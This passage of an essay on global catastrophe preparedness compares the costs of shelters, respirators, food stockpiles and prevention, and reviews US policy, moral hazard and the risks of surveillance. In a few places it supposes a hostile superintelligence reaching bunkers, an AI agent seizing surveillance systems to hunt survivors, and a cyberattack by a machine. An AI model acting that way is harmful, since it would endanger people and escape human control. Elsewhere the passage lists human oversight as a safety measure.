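Protecting many people against one danger can cost less than a dedicated refuge for 150. Beckstead collected the private shelter prices from sellers in 2014, and the grain figure assumes 0.6 kilograms per person a day at 250 dollars a tonne.

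| Measure | Main dangers it covers | Cost per person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reusable rubber respirator | airborne disease, radioactive dust | $20 to $80 |
| A year's grain, before storage | loss of harvests | about $55 |
| Powered respirator with a fan | airborne disease, radioactive dust | $600 to $2,500 |
| Filtered tent for mirror bacteria | airborne disease | about $7,700 |
| Place in a private shelter | fallout, distant blasts, disasters of up to a few years | $17,000 to $80,000 |
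| Place in Jebari's refuge | long disasters, including unforeseen ones | $13 million to $133 million |

Rubber respirators look especially good because people can reuse them. At the daily costs in *The four pillars*, a six-month supply costs 18 to 90 dollars per person. Disposable N95 masks cost 45 to 90 dollars for the same period and protect roughly a tenth as well. The best equipment the paper lists, a sealed suit with its own air supply, reduces exposure about a millionfold for 50 to 100 dollars a day. Patel and colleagues want a 15-millionfold reduction for people who work outdoors among mirror bacteria.

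Grain is cheap per person but hard to stockpile for everyone. A year's supply for the world is about 1.8 billion tonnes, or 60 per cent of the annual cereal harvest, and would cost around 450 billion dollars. Buying it quickly would make prices soar and leave poor people hungry, so governments would have to build up the stock over decades. Five years' supply would cost more than 2 trillion dollars, excluding the cost of building silos.

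Producing food without much sunlight would avoid most of that storage. Wood and straw consist largely of cellulose, which people can't digest but enzymes can break down into sugar. The trees have already grown, so a paper mill converted to make sugar could keep working under a dark sky. Some bacteria turn natural gas into protein, and some seaweeds grow in dim light. Jehn and colleagues note that countries with many paper mills, breweries and biorefineries have more factories they could convert. Conversion would take months, during which people would have to rely on stored grain. It would also require electricity, spare parts and trade, so these foods would be more useful in a volcanic winter than after a war that destroyed the factories.

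Giving everyone a place in a private shelter would cost at least $140 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. But not everyone needs a place for humanity to survive. At the $50,000 each that Vivos advertised, 5,000 places would cost $250 million. The same amount would buy $50 respirators for 5 million people. Refuges are therefore an expensive way to save lives, but they might be a cheap way to prevent extinction if they worked and people were inside when the disaster struck.

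The cost of prevention is the hardest to estimate. An agreement not to create mirror bacteria would need little equipment, but scientists would give up some research and governments would have to enforce the agreement. Prevention can also protect everyone, including people who would never reach a shelter.

### Published estimates and their assumptions

Matheny's 2007 paper contains an early estimate of the cost of preventing extinction. He imagined a 20-billion-dollar asteroid defence that halved a one-in-a-million risk of extinction over a century. If humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years with 10 billion people alive at any time, the defence saves

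0.0000005 × 1,600,000 × 10 billion = 8 billion expected years of life,

at 2.50 dollars each. Counting only the 10 billion people alive at the time, the same defence saves 5,000 expected lives at 4 million dollars each. If those people have 40 years left on average, that is 100,000 dollars per year of life, or 40,000 times Matheny's figure. Nearly all of the benefit comes from people who don't yet exist and from a guess about how long humanity would last.

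David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce estimated in 2016 that planning, research and development for food without sunlight would save lives at no more than 400 dollars each. They assumed a 1 per cent chance each year that the world loses a tenth of its food production, and about 500 million expected deaths if it does. Both assumptions favour their case. People could replace much of a 10 per cent loss by feeding less grain to animals, although the poorest might still be unable to afford it. If the chance and the death toll were each a tenth as large, the maximum cost would rise to 40,000 dollars per life. That is much more than the best charities in poor countries spend to save a life, but far less than rich countries routinely spend to prevent a death. Denkenberger later co-founded an organisation that promotes such foods, so an independent estimate would be useful.

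The biosecurity figures depend just as heavily on the starting risk. Snyder-Beattie puts the risk of extinction from a biological catastrophe at 1 to 3 per cent in our lifetimes. His team thinks his four-part plan could cut such risks by at least half, according to the introduction to a 2025 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. If the risk is 2 per cent and the plan halves it for a billion dollars, the risk falls by one percentage point, and each hundredth of a point costs 10 million dollars. The tournament's superforecasters put the risk from engineered pathogens at 0.01 per cent by 2100. At that level of risk, each hundredth of a point would cost 2 billion dollars, 200 times as much. The billion dollars also leaves out medical treatments, the fourth part of the plan.

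But unlike a refuge, the plan would save lives in a pandemic that was nowhere near killing everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh similarly argues that nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage would be bad enough to strongly justify prevention, even though it is unclear whether they could cause extinction. A civilisation that handles them well would also be better prepared for any worse danger that comes later.

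### One funder's view since 2014

Open Philanthropy based its 2014 decision against shelters on a 32-hour review by Beckstead. It concluded that research on other approaches to global catastrophes was probably more promising "at this point".

Since then the organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, has become a leading advocate of protected buildings. Its *Request for Proposals, Biosecurity*, which closed in May 2026, invited projects on clean air, protective equipment, safeguards for AI and biotechnology, and policy. A member of its biosecurity team has also listed larger food stockpiles among the projects they would like someone to take on.

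The funder's view has changed less than it seems. In 2014 it already thought there were better ways than shelters to deal with an engineered pandemic. Masks and filtered workplaces are two such ways, because they protect many people and keep power stations and farms running. The funder's newer interest in protected buildings does not imply that it now favours sealed refuges for a few hundred people.

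### What the United States has done

In December 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of its annual defence bill. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report expert estimates of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. The Secretary must also add an annex to each federal emergency operations plan containing a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs in a catastrophe. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) must test the strategy in an exercise, and a report to Congress must follow.

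The law requires unusually pessimistic planning. The strategy has to work even if transport, communications, energy, health care and water have failed, state and local governments have largely stopped functioning, and the armed forces are too busy to help. It also has to promote "non-reliance on government relief". Most disaster plans count on help from outside the affected area, but a global catastrophe might leave no unaffected area to send it.

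However, the section that requires the annex sets no deadline for it. FEMA must hold the exercise within a year of the annex, and the report to Congress is due within a year of the exercise, so neither deadline starts until the annex exists.

In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, which RAND carried out for the government, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) cover AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. They conclude that overall risk has risen in recent years and will probably rise further over the next decade, though they expect the danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay the same or fall.

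Many of the numbers needed to put these findings into the shelter formula are missing, and the best figures are for the natural dangers that contribute least to the total risk. A volcanic supereruption happens about once in 15,000 years, which gives a chance of 0.2 per cent over 30 years, and an asteroid about 3 kilometres wide hits the Earth roughly once in 10 million years. For nuclear war, Willis and colleagues cite estimates for this century that range from negligible to more than 80 per cent. They call the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain.

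Their list of possible measures includes bomb shelters, evacuation and stocks of food and medicine for nuclear war. For AI, it includes building safer systems, pausing development until safety procedures exist, human oversight, and the ability to undo changes to a system. The AI entry for response and recovery is "not applicable" because the possible outcomes are too uncertain. That fairly describes current knowledge, but some preparations would be useful whatever the AI did. For example, local water pumps that work without the internet would help after a cyberattack by a machine, a government or a criminal gang.

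Willis and colleagues recommend detailed plans only for dangers with adequate evidence, and more research and flexible planning for the rest. This approach is risky because evidence about a new weapon may not appear until somebody uses it.

Since 2025, FEMA has had more immediate problems. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026) describes concerns about understaffing and spending controls, and discusses whether the agency will still be able to coordinate responses to major disasters. President Trump had suggested dissolving FEMA in its current form, and in May 2026 a council he appointed proposed replacing it with a leaner agency. CBS News' *Trump-appointed FEMA Review Council proposes major redesign of federal disaster response role* reports that the plan would give states far more responsibility for preparing for and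 recovering from disasters, although many of the changes need congressional approval. Brown's *FEMA's future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain* (2026) reports that by September the agency was rebuilding after a year of upheaval, but states still didn't know what disaster aid to expect.

Giving states more responsibility may work for floods and storms, but it conflicts with the 2022 law, which requires planners to assume that state governments might be inoperable. Stronger states could still help in a global catastrophe, because some might keep functioning if the federal government did not. They would need their own supplies and staff, which poorer states may not be able to afford.

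It is not publicly clear whether the annex exists. FEMA began its latest national exercise in April 2026 to test how well federal, state and private organisations coordinate, but it isn't clear whether this exercise tests the strategy in the 2022 law. Legis1, which reports on Congress, says the federal government has no formal system for tracking lessons from such exercises. A weakness found in one exercise could therefore remain at the next.

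### Bunkers for the people who take the risks

Moral hazard is the tendency of people to take more risks when they are protected from the consequences. In the early 1960s, critics of American fallout shelters argued that the shelters would make leaders and voters more willing to accept a nuclear war. Private bunkers raise a similar worry today. The writer Douglas Rushkoff has described a meeting at which five very rich men asked him how to keep control of their guards after society collapsed.

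Suppose the head of a company thinks its project has a 5 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe that would kill her, and that a private bunker would halve her chance of dying in it. The bunker would reduce her own risk to 2.5 per cent but leave her neighbours' risk at 5 per cent.

In the layered model, a refuge that lowers e by a tenth still reduces the risk of extinction unless extra recklessness raises c by more than 11 per cent (because 1 / 0.9 is 1.11). The margin is much smaller for expected deaths. With the numbers used earlier, the refuge prevents about 410,000 expected deaths, and raising c by half a per cent, from 10 to 10.05, causes as many.

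Nobody has measured how bunkers affect such decisions, but there are good reasons to expect a small effect. Most people who own a private shelter have no influence over nuclear weapons or advanced AI. Those who do would still lose their friends, companies and way of life in a catastrophe. An AI developer who believes that a hostile superintelligence could reach any bunker would also take no comfort from owning one. The objection is strongest when the people who control a danger have reserved places for themselves. Jebari's plan to fill a refuge mostly by lottery largely avoids this problem, since a minister would have no better chance of a place than anyone else.

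### Who gets a place in a secret refuge

Taxpayers can reasonably ask who will be inside a refuge they pay for, but if the government answers in full, it may also tell an enemy where to look.

A government could publish the lottery's rules, the number of places and the cost, and let a small group of judges or legislators inspect the site in secret. Outsiders would then know that the selection was fair without knowing the location. But some outsiders would have to trust the inspectors, and each inspector is another person who could reveal the site.

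Even a fair lottery would give very few people a place. If a refuge for 150 Americans replaced its whole crew every year for 50 years, 7,500 people would serve, or about one in 45,000 Americans. Its defenders can reply that the refuge exists to benefit future generations and whoever survives outside, and that the people inside are doing a job, like the crew of a lifeboat station. This reply works for a refuge whose occupants have to help with recovery, but not for a bunker that protects only senior officials and their families.

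Resentment could also do practical harm. Jehn and colleagues cite research in which trust in government and in other people was among the main predictors of how well countries did early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Among places that were not islands, those with lower income inequality had fewer excess deaths. These are correlations, so they don't prove that a secret bunker would lead to more deaths. But people who learn that officials have secretly saved themselves may be less willing to follow the stay-at-home instructions that a pandemic response depends on.

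Switzerland avoids most of this problem by having shelters for everyone. A country that is also worried about a hostile agent could add a few secret sites, but it should justify them as a separate programme with its own purpose.

### Safety systems that list everyone

A government can use registers, cameras and phone data to trace infections, stop an attack or check that everyone has reached a shelter. A hostile agent could seize the same systems and use them to find people. Bostrom's panopticon is the extreme case, but ordinary records are enough to do harm. In March 1943, members of the Dutch resistance set fire to Amsterdam's population registry because the occupiers were using it to hunt Jews and check for forged papers. They destroyed only about 15 per cent of the cards.

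On the tournament's forecasts, a very small increase in the risk from AI would cancel the benefits of surveillance. If worldwide monitoring halved the 0.01 per cent risk of extinction from engineered pathogens but raised the risk from AI from 0.38 per cent to anything above 0.385 per cent, it would increase the overall risk of extinction. Someone who puts the biological risk at 2 per cent would accept an increase in AI risk of up to one percentage point in exchange for the same halving. Neither calculation includes the harm that a despotic government could do with such a system without killing everybody.

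Planners can often get most of the safety benefit while collecting much less data. Testing a city's sewage can reveal a new disease without showing who has it. A phone can alert its owner to contact with an infected person without using a central list, and delete the record after two weeks. If towns keep their shelter assignments on paper, an attacker would have to visit thousands of offices instead of breaking into one computer. Paper is slower when rescuers need to know who is missing, and deleted records can't help investigators find the source of an outbreak months later. These drawbacks seem acceptable when the danger is a hostile agent with access to every network.

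Some measures against one danger also happen to help against another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that travel restrictions in a pandemic could slow research on a treatment, but might also make it harder for malicious groups to act. The restrictions could have an equally mixed effect on surveillance, because people who stay at home spread less disease but are easier to find.

### Questions to answer before funding a shelter

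- Which disaster would kill everyone without this shelter but leave the people inside alive? If farmers in Australia or crews at sea would survive it anyway, the shelter may save its occupants but adds almost nothing to humanity's chances.
- How long would the danger last, and which essential item would run out first?
- Could the danger be an agent that looks for survivors? If so, the planner needs to explain who would stop the agent, and how the people inside would learn that it was safe to come out without revealing themselves.
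- How many people would be inside on an ordinary Tuesday?
- What single event could disable this site and the others at the same time?
- How much would the same money reduce the risk if it went to prevention, masks or food, and would the answer change if the risk from hostile agents were twice as high or half as high?
- Who will pay for maintenance in 30 years? Britain stocked its Cold War bunkers with up to three months of food, then closed them and sold them off between 1998 and 2004.
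- Would the plan still be acceptable, and would the shelter still work, if a newspaper published the location and the list of occupants?
- What test could the shelter fail before anyone depends on it? Volunteers could live inside for a year with the doors shut and no deliveries, and the funder could agree in advance to stop paying if they had to open them.
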